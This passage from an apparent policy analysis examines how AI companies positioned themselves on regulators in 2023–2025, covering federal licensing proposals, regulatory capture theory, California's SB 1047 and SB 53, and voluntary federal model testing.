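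Google took a position close to IBM's in June 2023, in comments to the Commerce Department, which had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. It opposed a "Department of AI" and proposed a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which a central body such as NIST would advise the regulators of each sector. Google argued that AI raises different problems in banking and in medicine, and that the regulators of those industries understand them better than a new agency would. Because the central body would have no power over companies and the sector regulators would have power only within their own fields, nobody could withhold permission for a general-purpose model as such.

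### Microsoft's blueprint and OpenAI's international authority

Microsoft sided with Altman. In a blueprint published on 25 May 2023, it divided AI into layers. Existing courts and regulators would deal with applications, the products that people use. Microsoft wanted new law, and preferably a new agency, to license the most capable models on which applications are built. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and have experts test the model before release.

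Microsoft also wanted to license the data centres that run these models. This would give the government a second place to intervene, since an operator could cut off a dangerous model even if its developer refused. But Microsoft is one of the few companies that own such data centres, so a rule that allows powerful models to run only in licensed ones would send it customers, whether or not Microsoft proposed the rule for that reason.

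Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", a short post by Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They argued that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI. This authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. Companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold would need no licences or audits. Altman had also mentioned the IAEA at the hearing, and thought the United States could lead because of its power over the companies and the limited supply of advanced chips.

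The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries keep their promises, while national regulators license the reactors. So the post's proposal did not replace the domestic agency that Altman had described to Kennedy, and an international authority could hardly work without national bodies to carry out its decisions.

| Position in 2023 | New agency | Licence | Treatment of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
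| IBM | Not instead of existing regulators | Possibly for some tools | Lighter rules for low-risk uses |
| Google | No, NIST would advise sector regulators | Not proposed | Each sector's own rules |
| Microsoft | Yes, preferably | For highly capable models and the data centres that run them | Existing law for applications |
| Altman's written testimony | None named | Licence or registration above a threshold | Outside the licensing rules |
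| Altman's answers to senators | Yes | Yes, and the agency could withdraw it | A lighter framework |
| OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" | An international authority | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment | No licences or audits |

### Would a licence protect the established companies?

Critics answered that licences would protect the companies asking for them. Marcus warned at the hearing that the government could end up with something like greenwashing, in which "we just keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". Altman himself had warned, moments before Marcus did, against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". The criticism depends on claims about costs, control of entry and expertise, some of which are stronger than others.

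The cost of a licence is said to burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose that the tests, audits and lawyers for one application cost $20 million (an invented figure). That would be 1 percent of annual sales for a company that sells $2 billion a year, and all of the annual sales of a company that sells $20 million. Evidence from other industries gives the claim some support. The economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. After Congress required drug companies in 1962 to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, innovation fell more at small companies than at large ones.

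For the most powerful AI models, though, applying for a licence would cost little compared with building the model. Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. He told Booker that only a few companies could train the most advanced models because of the resources required, and this would be true with or without a licensing requirement. A newcomer that can raise that much money can probably pay for an audit.

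Delay is a more serious problem. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and could afford to wait. A start-up with one product and a year's cash might not survive a review that long, even if the agency eventually approved the model.

In Stigler's account, the Civil Aeronautics Board could keep new airlines out because, to get a licence, an airline had to show that the public needed its service. The board could therefore refuse a safe airline if the route already had enough airlines. Altman instead proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities. If every company whose model passes gets a licence, the agency can't cap the number of companies. A licensing law would be much more suspect if it let officials consider whether the market needs another model.

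However, Altman told Booker that having only a few leading developers had dangers but also benefits, because "the fewer of us that you really have to keep a careful eye on", the easier the oversight. He added that consumers needed enough companies to have a choice. Still, an agency that accepted his point about oversight would have a safety reason to keep the field small, even without pressure from the industry.

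Altman accepted a licence that the agency could withdraw, which would put OpenAI at risk along with everyone else. This complicates the charge that OpenAI wanted only a barrier against newcomers, because a company with only that aim would ask for a licence that is hard to get but can't be withdrawn.

The claim about expertise is the hardest to answer. The people who understand the most powerful models mostly work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and, without money and scientists, "you guys will run circles around them". An agency without those resources might be slow, or it might approve whatever the companies submitted, and a licence would then give the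 public false confidence.

Marcus proposed letting independent scientists examine models before release, so that the agency would not have to rely on the developers' account. This would help if companies had to grant access. Altman's independent auditors could do the same, provided that developers could not choose the most lenient ones. Existing regulators would also be short of experts, since the FTC doesn't employ many people who can test a language model. The shortage is therefore a better argument for a bigger budget than against a licence.

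### How much the threshold helps small developers

Altman's reply to the charge was that most small companies would never need a licence. This is true on the day the law takes effect, and the exemption would spare many firms, including those that build products on OpenAI's models. But those firms are mainly OpenAI's customers, and the critics were worried about its future competitors. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI would have to cross the licensing threshold at some point. The threshold moves the barrier from a company's founding to the moment when it begins to challenge the leaders. The barrier would still exist, but the company may have the money to cope with it by then, which is a real improvement.

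A licensing threshold fixed at a dangerous capability also covers more developers over time, because better methods let small teams build what only the richest companies could build a few years earlier. Licensing only the few most advanced models at any moment would keep small developers exempt, but it would also exempt a model that can help make a pathogen once several better models exist. Legislators eventually have to choose between protecting small developers and covering every dangerous model.

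Marcus suggested measuring the number of users instead. He was most concerned about companies releasing a model to 100 million people without outside review, and thought that releases to one million or ten million would let them find problems sooner. Such a rule would leave a start-up plenty of room to grow, but it would do little about a model that a handful of people could use to cause a catastrophe.

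Licensing is a problem for open-source developers even with a size threshold, because once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. The agency can withdraw a developer's licence, but the copies will still work. A cautious agency would therefore have reason to refuse such releases above the threshold, and this would favour OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its most powerful models private, over Meta.

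### How a fair regulator can favour large firms

Licensing could help established companies even if they had no influence over the agency. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modeled a regulator that approves new drugs and found that larger and older companies would do better even if all companies had equal political influence and equally good products.

His regulator has to decide when to stop studying a drug and approve it. The regulator sees harm in clinical trials, which Carpenter writes as

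X(t) = μt + σz(t).

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is a random term, and σ sets how strongly that randomness affects the results. The regulator can't see μ and has to estimate it. Approval is hard to reverse, and a dangerous drug would damage the agency's reputation for protecting the public. So the regulator waits until the estimated danger is low enough that more evidence is no longer worth the delay, even if the benefits seem to exceed the danger sooner.

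A company with a long record shortens the wait. Leaving aside some detail, the regulator's remaining uncertainty about a drug after a review of length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1/(s + V) + t/σ²),

where s is the uncertainty about any new drug and V is the uncertainty about the company. Take s = 1 and σ² = 4, and let V be 1 for a newcomer and close to 0 for a company that has submitted many drugs. The uncertainty starts at 2 for the newcomer and at 1 for the veteran. After two months the newcomer's figure is 1/(1/2 + 2/4), which is 1. The regulator has spent two months on the newcomer to reach the point where the veteran's review began. (The numbers are invented, and approval also depends on how dangerous the drug looks.)

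The advantage can persist even when the veteran's safety record is worse than average, because the regulator at least knows what to expect from it. Carpenter also found that the first drug for a disease is approved faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better. Patients press the agency hard for a first treatment and less for later ones.

Familiarity with the agency would probably help AI companies too. If the agency had been created in 2023, OpenAI and a few others would have applied first and built up records while newcomers were still training their first models. The effect would be weaker if models changed so much between generations that a good record proved little. The finding about first drugs applies less well to AI, because a general-purpose model doesn't serve a separate group of people with no alternative, as the first drug for a disease does.

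Carpenter mainly objected to how Stigler drew conclusions. Stigler advised scholars to infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects, so if large firms gain, they probably arranged it. In Carpenter's model, large firms gain without arranging anything, so their gain alone is not proof that they did. If a licensing agency had given OpenAI quicker approvals, critics would have wrongly taken this as proof of capture. Carpenter proposed a better test: compare large and small firms that have submitted the same number of products. If size no longer matters, familiarity explains the large firms' advantage.

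His result suggests that independence alone won't make an agency fair to newcomers. A commission that ignored all lobbying would still know more about OpenAI than about a company founded last year. It could narrow the gap by publishing its tests, so newcomers could run them before applying, or by assigning staff to guide first-time applicants.

### One industry, one agency

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey gave a different reason for caution in a 1992 article on how politicians design agencies. He argued that an agency regulating a single industry is easier for that industry to capture than an agency regulating several. Officials at a single-industry agency hear mostly from one set of companies, and the agency has little reason to exist if those companies disappear. When an agency regulates several industries with conflicting interests, each industry watches the others and complains when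 officials favour a rival. Macey thought politicians understood this and could choose a narrow agency to preserve a bargain with one group.

By this argument, a licensing agency for frontier AI would fare badly because it would deal with perhaps half a dozen companies. Google's hub-and-spoke arrangement looks better because a banking regulator hears from banks that buy AI as well as from the companies that sell it, and the banks want someone else to be responsible when a model fails. Google might also gain from the arrangement, because no agency in it would have the power to stop a model.

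Macey's argument is weaker if the companies disagree with one another, as they did in 2023, when IBM and Google opposed the agency that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted. Companies with rival interests could monitor one another inside a single-industry agency, but this would help less on matters where they agree, such as keeping fines low.

Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had the same worry but proposed something more drastic. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he wanted Congress to let anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court. Judges and juries hear every kind of case, so an industry can't easily win them over. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI but welcomed clearer laws. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits, but he said they can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example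 on misinformation spread in billions of small pieces.

Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is a powerful tool. That is true for harms a company can pay for, because a careful company will spend money now to avoid a larger bill later. The threat works poorly for the disasters Altman cited as the reason for licensing. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damages would exceed what its developer could pay, and the developer would have no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that amount. The case for approval before release is strongest for these harms.

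### Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before another Senate committee, the Commerce Committee, at a hearing on winning the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union into heavy-handed government approval of AI before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

Cruz's question misdescribed European law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify regulators, assess risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get a licence before release. Approval before release was much closer to what Altman had recommended to Kennedy two years earlier.

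Altman's main reason was competition. He thought that the American lead over China was not large and that American companies needed to move fast. He also said that OpenAI could hardly comply with fifty different sets of state rules, and asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. He had already raised the concern about competition in 2023, when he supported an agency despite it. When Welch asked him then about the dangers of an agency, the first one he named was that it might slow American industry while "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

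Altman did not take the opportunity to propose licences for a few extremely powerful models, though he could have done so consistently if he objected only to heavy-handed approval of everything. In 2023 he had told Hirono that the need for a licensing scheme would grow with the power of the technology. Models had become much more capable by 2025, so by his own argument the case for licensing was stronger.

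The international side of his plan may explain part of the change. In 2023 he thought that America's hold on the chip supply could help it set standards that other countries would have to join. A licence puts American companies at less of a disadvantage if their foreign competitors need one too. By 2025 such an agreement looked unlikely, and a licence that applied only in the United States would have slowed OpenAI without slowing Chinese laboratories.

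Self-interest would also explain the change. If OpenAI had wanted the licence to keep out competitors, it became much less useful for that once strong competitors included Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to download. The threat of tough regulation had also receded under Trump, which is when a firm that fits the opponents' role in Moe's theory would lose interest in an agency. We can't tell from Altman's words at the two hearings which explanation is right.

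A revocable licence also carried a political risk, which became easier to see in 2025, when Elon Musk was a senior adviser to the president. Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI. If the White House had controlled a licensing agency, an administration he advised could have taken OpenAI's main product off the market. Altman did not mention this risk at the hearing.

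## A state board with power to write rules: California's SB 1047

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to create an AI regulator. Over the next six months, lawmakers amended the bill to move the regulator to a different part of the state government, put a board above it, and then cut most of it. The companies' letters responded to a specific text that was heading for a vote, so they are better evidence of what the companies would accept than testimony like Altman's about an agency that nobody had drafted.

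The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have to be able to shut a model down and to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and guarding against its dangers. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state Attorney General would enforce these duties in court.

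### From a division to a board

The March 2024 version of the bill would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the division would review the annual certifications that developers signed under penalty of perjury, advise the Attorney General on violations, publish anonymised reports of safety incidents and accredit outside certifiers. It would also issue guidance, which developers would have to implement if they could not rule out hazardous capabilities before training. The division could not refuse anyone permission to train a model, but its guidance would have had nearly the force of a rule for the riskiest models.

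In June the Assembly moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, a larger body that includes the Department of Technology, and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three of the board's five members, from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was formally true, because no official would have approved a model. But under the June text, a developer releasing a covered model from 2028 would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the division. Such a certificate is close to a licence, even if a private firm issues it. On 3 July the Assembly replaced the certificate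 with an annual audit report and dropped the accreditation.

Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Developers now only had to "consider" the division's guidance. The division could change the computing thresholds by regulation, draft model jury instructions and charge fees to cover its costs, though it could spend the fees only with the legislature's approval. The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation, without showing that anyone had suffered harm. But an order to shut down or delete a model required harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

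On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that abolished the division. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the change as an answer to people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments gave the division's three most important duties to the Government Operations Agency itself and expanded the board to nine members, starting in January 2026.

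| Seats | Required background | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
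| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | None specified | Senate Rules Committee |

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, required the Government Operations Agency, by January 2027 and every year after that, to set the computing thresholds, write binding rules for the auditors who checked developers, and publish non-binding guidance on preventing critical harm. The board had to approve all three before they took effect, and the Attorney General was still responsible for enforcement.

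The board would have had little independence, because the bill did very little to stop politicians from removing members they disliked. Members had to be free of outside influence, could not take instructions from anyone and could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry member would have had to come from a smaller firm or give up a stake in a large one. But each member served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, and a new governor could have dismissed five of the nine members and the board's executive officer at once.

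The final text also required the auditor rules and the guidance to be at least consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. This probably looked safe in August 2024, since the institute had the expertise that California lacked. But when the institute became CAISI nine months later, California's rules would have been tied to an office whose direction the state's political opponents had just changed.

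### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July, while the division was still in the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised its support if the committee accepted all its amendments, and said it might support the bill if the committee accepted only some.

Anthropic agreed with much of the bill's purpose. It thought that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that every frontier developer should have a safety protocol. Its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic objected to the bill's provisions on who would judge these protocols and when.

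It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. By July the division's guidance was no longer binding and companies only had to consider it, but pre-harm enforcement could still have made it work as a rule in practice. A protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and a court deciding what was reasonable could easily have used the guidance as its standard. The division would also have advised the Attorney General on violations and proposed the jury instructions.

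Anthropic thought the board would often write bad rules. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first of its kind and less than a year old, and the first product launch under it had still exposed many ambiguities. State officials had never built a frontier model, and the company saw a substantial risk that they would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes.

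Anthropic also worried that the division would have wide latitude and, "depending on its opinions or political agenda", might harm frontier developers, start-ups or innovation in general. This closely resembles Moe's political uncertainty, except that the winners in Moe's account would ask for the agency to be insulated from politics, while Anthropic asked for the division to be abolished.

Anthropic proposed liability instead. The state would require developers of models that cost more than $100 million to publish a safety protocol but let them decide its contents. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate such misuse and take reasonable steps against it, because they can train a model to refuse to help. A laptop maker, by contrast,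 can't realistically prevent an attack planned on its laptop, so courts would not blame it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol or made materially false statements about it, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

### Fines before harm or liability after it

Liability makes use of what the companies know. An official doesn't need to work out the best test for a dangerous capability if the developer will have to pay for choosing a poor one. Anthropic also thought that this would appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in but would be liable if they were wrong.

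The trouble, as with the lawsuits that Hawley wanted, is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose that a precaution costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average it saves the public $1 billion, so it is worth taking. A developer that could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt would save only 1 percent of that, or $200 million, and on a purely financial calculation it would skip the precaution. (The numbers are invented, and a real company would also care about its reputation and its employees' lives.)

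Fines imposed before any harm occurs can make up some of the difference. If the model had used $1 billion of computing power, the July bill would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million. Added to the $200 million, that is still well below the cost of the precaution. The $300 million maximum for a repeat violation would just close the gap, provided the company was certain to get caught. So the July bill was less severe than its critics suggested, and it would have worked best against a company that broke the rules repeatedly.

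Fines also require someone to decide in advance that the precaution is necessary. If officials choose a useless precaution, every company wastes money on it. The disagreement is over whether officials would make more mistakes, or more expensive ones, than companies that don't bear all the losses from a disaster.

### What the August amendments changed

The table compares Anthropic's main demands with the final bill, and shows which side of Moe's lists each demand resembles.

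| Anthropic's demand | Final bill | Place on Moe's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but three duties passed to the Government Operations Agency under a larger board | Opponents (weak powers) |
| Allow enforcement before harm only over missing, ignored or misreported protocols and imminent catastrophe | Fines on developers only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders possible earlier | Opponents (weak powers) |
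| Let officials raise the computing threshold after public comment | Officials could move it up or down, with the board's approval | Opponents (weak powers, a right to take part) |
| Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of the company's protocol | Accepted | Neither list |
| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the division | Accepted, with full copies for the Attorney General on request | Neither list |
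| Protect fewer kinds of whistleblowing, and exclude contractors | Mostly refused | Opponents (obstacles to effective work) |
| Report safety incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours | Refused | Opponents (delay) |
| Drop criminal penalties for false certifications | Accepted | Opponents (weak powers) |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | A duty, on neither list |
| Drop uniform public prices for models and computing | Accepted | A duty, on neither list |

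Every demand about the regulator's powers or its information matches what the bill's opponents wanted. The threshold demand is the most revealing, because officials could only have raised the threshold, so the law would have covered fewer models over time. A safety regulator would also want the power to lower it, in case developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computing. The liability demand doesn't fit this pattern, because it would have increased Anthropic's own legal exposure, which an opponent that only wanted a weak law would not have volunteered for. Publication doesn't fit either, because it lets journalists and rival companies check a protocol no matter who controls the government.

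In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 21 August and signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. The legislature had limited fines more than Anthropic asked. A company that failed to publish its protocol would have faced no civil fine unless the failure caused harm or an imminent risk, whereas Anthropic's July proposal would have let the state act against it straight away. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order publication.

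Amodei still had concerns, one of which was court orders. The July text let courts order a model changed, shut down or deleted only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text no longer named these remedies, but it also dropped that condition, so judges would apply California's ordinary law. According to Calvin, that law allows an order only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Amodei thought this power was much narrower than the old pre-harm enforcement but still "a vector for overreach".

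His other concern was the rules for private auditors. In the earlier version of the bill, audits would have begun in 2028 and the division could issue only guidance on them. In the final bill, audits began in 2026 and the Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors. A company had to undergo the audit but did not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and the state's safety guidance was not binding. But the auditor had to assess compliance with all of the developers' duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. If the state told auditors what reasonable care looked like, a company that did something else could get a bad report. The company would have to publish that report in redacted form, and the Attorney General could use it in court. The state could have regained in this way the prescriptive power that Anthropic had opposed in July.

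Amodei's own best understanding was that this would not happen. The bill's text supports him, because it required the auditor rules to concern the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the auditing process. A rule telling auditors which safety tests a model must pass would have been hard to defend as a rule about process. The binding rules also had a good purpose, because developers would choose and pay their own auditors and could otherwise look for a lenient one.

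### The other companies and Andreessen Horowitz

OpenAI objected mainly to having a state regulator rather than a federal one. Its letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, had "OPPOSE" in its heading, and OpenAI (2024) restated its support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and asked for federal policies "rather than state ones", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill and that Congress was unlikely to act. OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a national agency. But Congress was not creating a federal regulator, so in practice OpenAI was asking to have no regulator for the time being.

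Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta objected mainly to the duties it placed on developers, because a law that holds developers responsible for modified copies of their models burdens a company that publishes its weights more than one that keeps them private. Google had already opposed a "Department of AI" in 2023, but it said less in public about which parts of the California bill it most opposed. Microsoft had asked for a federal licensing agency that year and did not campaign for California's much weaker regulator. Trade associations, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed the bill, and they can do this without any member having to defend the position in its own name. But Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill.

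Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, objected to almost everything in the bill. Its main complaint about the regulator, in a letter of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), was that the division could change the thresholds with "unchecked discretion" and that start-ups would increasingly fall under its control. This was partly wrong, because the division could adjust the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold for newly trained models, and it had to take federal standards and outside comments into account. But the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so the division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold far enough to reach small firms. The August amendments fixed this by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, a figure no agency could change.

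The firm used weaker evidence to argue that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. It said that at least three models had already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But it was counting the computing used for each model's entire training, while the threshold counted only further training of a model that the bill already covered. It also noted that several start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it on computing for a single model.

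Most of its other objections were to the duties. Executives would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and auditors would have to check compliance although the field had no agreed measures of AI safety. The firm also disliked the required shutdown capability and the new liability. Large companies have "armies of lawyers", it argued, so these costs would help them compete with start-ups. This is Stigler's argument about barriers to entry, made here by an investor that stood to gain if the bill failed. The firm also claimed that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, an objection that would apply to any state regulator of AI.

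Like Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz disliked the division's discretion and the perjury clause. But it wanted to regulate AI products and leave their developers mostly alone, while Anthropic wanted to make developers liable for what their models helped others do.

### Did Anthropic weaken the regulator?

The text strongly supports the view that it did. Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish the division and limit pre-harm enforcement, and three weeks later Wiener announced that he would do both. The state lost an office devoted to frontier AI, which would have had specialist duties funded by industry fees. Its successor, the Government Operations Agency, had many other responsibilities, and the final text gave it no power to charge developers fees. Legislators in Washington had worried most about expertise, and a part-time board of nine would not have replaced a full-time staff. The Los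 Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

But Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for the division's abolition. Andreessen Horowitz and others had also attacked the division, and Wiener said that the amendments answered "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Abolishing the division also mattered less than it might seem, because it never had the power to fine anyone or stop a release. The Attorney General had to go to court for both. Of the changes, the limit on fines did the most to reduce the threat to companies.

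Anthropic replied that safety protocols were "wet clay" and that prescriptive early rules could lock the industry into poor practices for years. For example, the July bill required a developer to specify its tests, in enough detail for others to repeat them, before a training run that might last several months. By the end of that run, the developer might know of better tests. The amendments instead required developers to record specific tests before release, which was better for both safety and the companies.

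When each company writes its own plan, a mistake can stay within one company and the others can copy whatever works, whereas a single state standard could spread an error across the whole industry. Amodei thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, as they do for aircraft and cars. He was therefore asking for a delay, which by his timetable would last until at least August 2026.

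But the argument does not justify abolishing the division. Rules do the most damage when nobody can change them quickly, and an agency can usually revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. The July bill required the division to review its guidance every two years and update it where necessary. Anthropic could have asked for faster revisions, or for guidance that courts must not treat as a standard, without asking to remove the staff whose job was to learn. Experimenting also works only if companies find out about one another's failures, so prompt incident reports are more valuable in a young field. Yet Anthropic wanted to give companies 15 days to report instead of 72 hours, because it thought the shorter deadline would distract people dealing with the incident.

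### The veto and SB 53

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May but gave the weakened version final approval by only 29–9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later quoted him. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the board for criticism, and dropping the division from the bill had not secured his signature.

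Newsom then convened a working group of academics and other experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. The new bill required large developers to publish a safety framework, much like SB 1047's protocol, and a report on each new model. It did not say what a framework must achieve. In July 2025 the bill still had two provisions that resembled SB 1047's system of regulation. The Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer by regulation, and the committee added independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers removed both to address opposition and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million a year. Meanwhile, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to align the state's rules with national standards, partly by counting companies' federal agreements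 as compliance.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law divides the regulator's work among existing offices. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions. No office is responsible for judging whether a company's framework is good enough. Business won a similar division of work in the bargain over OSHA, although OSHA can write and enforce rules.

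SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 letter more than it resembles either version of SB 1047. Companies decide what goes into their frameworks, and the state can fine them before any harm occurs if they fail to publish one, break it or mislead the public about it. They have 15 days to report most serious incidents, as Anthropic had asked. But the law omits both the specialist regulator and the liability clause that Anthropic had offered in its place and called the core of its proposal. In August 2024 Amodei had warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval, and he thought harder incentives were needed. SB 53 lets the state fine companies that break their commitments, but a company can limit its exposure to fines by committing to little.

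Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 anyway, on 8 September, before it passed. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. It would have preferred a federal law but didn't expect Washington to agree on one before powerful AI arrived. Its other main reason was that competition might tempt companies with increasingly powerful models to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a legal duty on all large developers would remove some of that temptation.

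The duty also meant little extra work for Anthropic, which, like several of its largest competitors, already published most of what the bill required. Any large developer that didn't would have more to do, so the law would help Anthropic against less careful rivals. That would also be good for the public, as long as the frameworks are worth following.

Anthropic also listed improvements it wanted. It suggested that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models and that developers should disclose more detail about their tests. It also wanted regulators to be able to "update rules as needed", a kind of power it had asked California to remove from the Frontier Model Division a year earlier. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the thresholds, with advice from the Department of Technology, which was originally supposed to house the division.

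## A federal body that tests models but cannot block them

SB 53 left California without an office that judges whether a company's safety plan is good enough. At the federal level, the companies have mostly supported a public body that examines the models themselves but has no authority over their release. It learns what a model can do and may advise the company, which decides what to do with the advice.

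The design has three versions. In voluntary testing, a company chooses whether to submit a model to the body, as companies now do with CAISI. In mandatory testing with advice only, the company must submit the model but may release it whatever the result. With published standards and no government testing, the body writes the methods and each company applies them to its own models, as with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. Only mandatory testing guarantees the government evidence that a company would rather keep to itself, because a company with a worrying model can skip a voluntary test or interpret a published standard loosely.

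### What the companies offered and what they wanted in return

In April 2023, a month before Altman's Senate testimony, Anthropic urged Congress to spend more on NIST's work on measuring AI systems, arguing that a government has to be able to measure a technology to manage it. It asked for no legal concession in return. Better measurement would still have helped Anthropic, since a company that advertises the safety of its models benefits when customers can compare them with others.

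In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, improve security, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

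The companies got no legal protection for their promises, but they got time before regulation. The promises were to last until regulation on much the same subjects took effect, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

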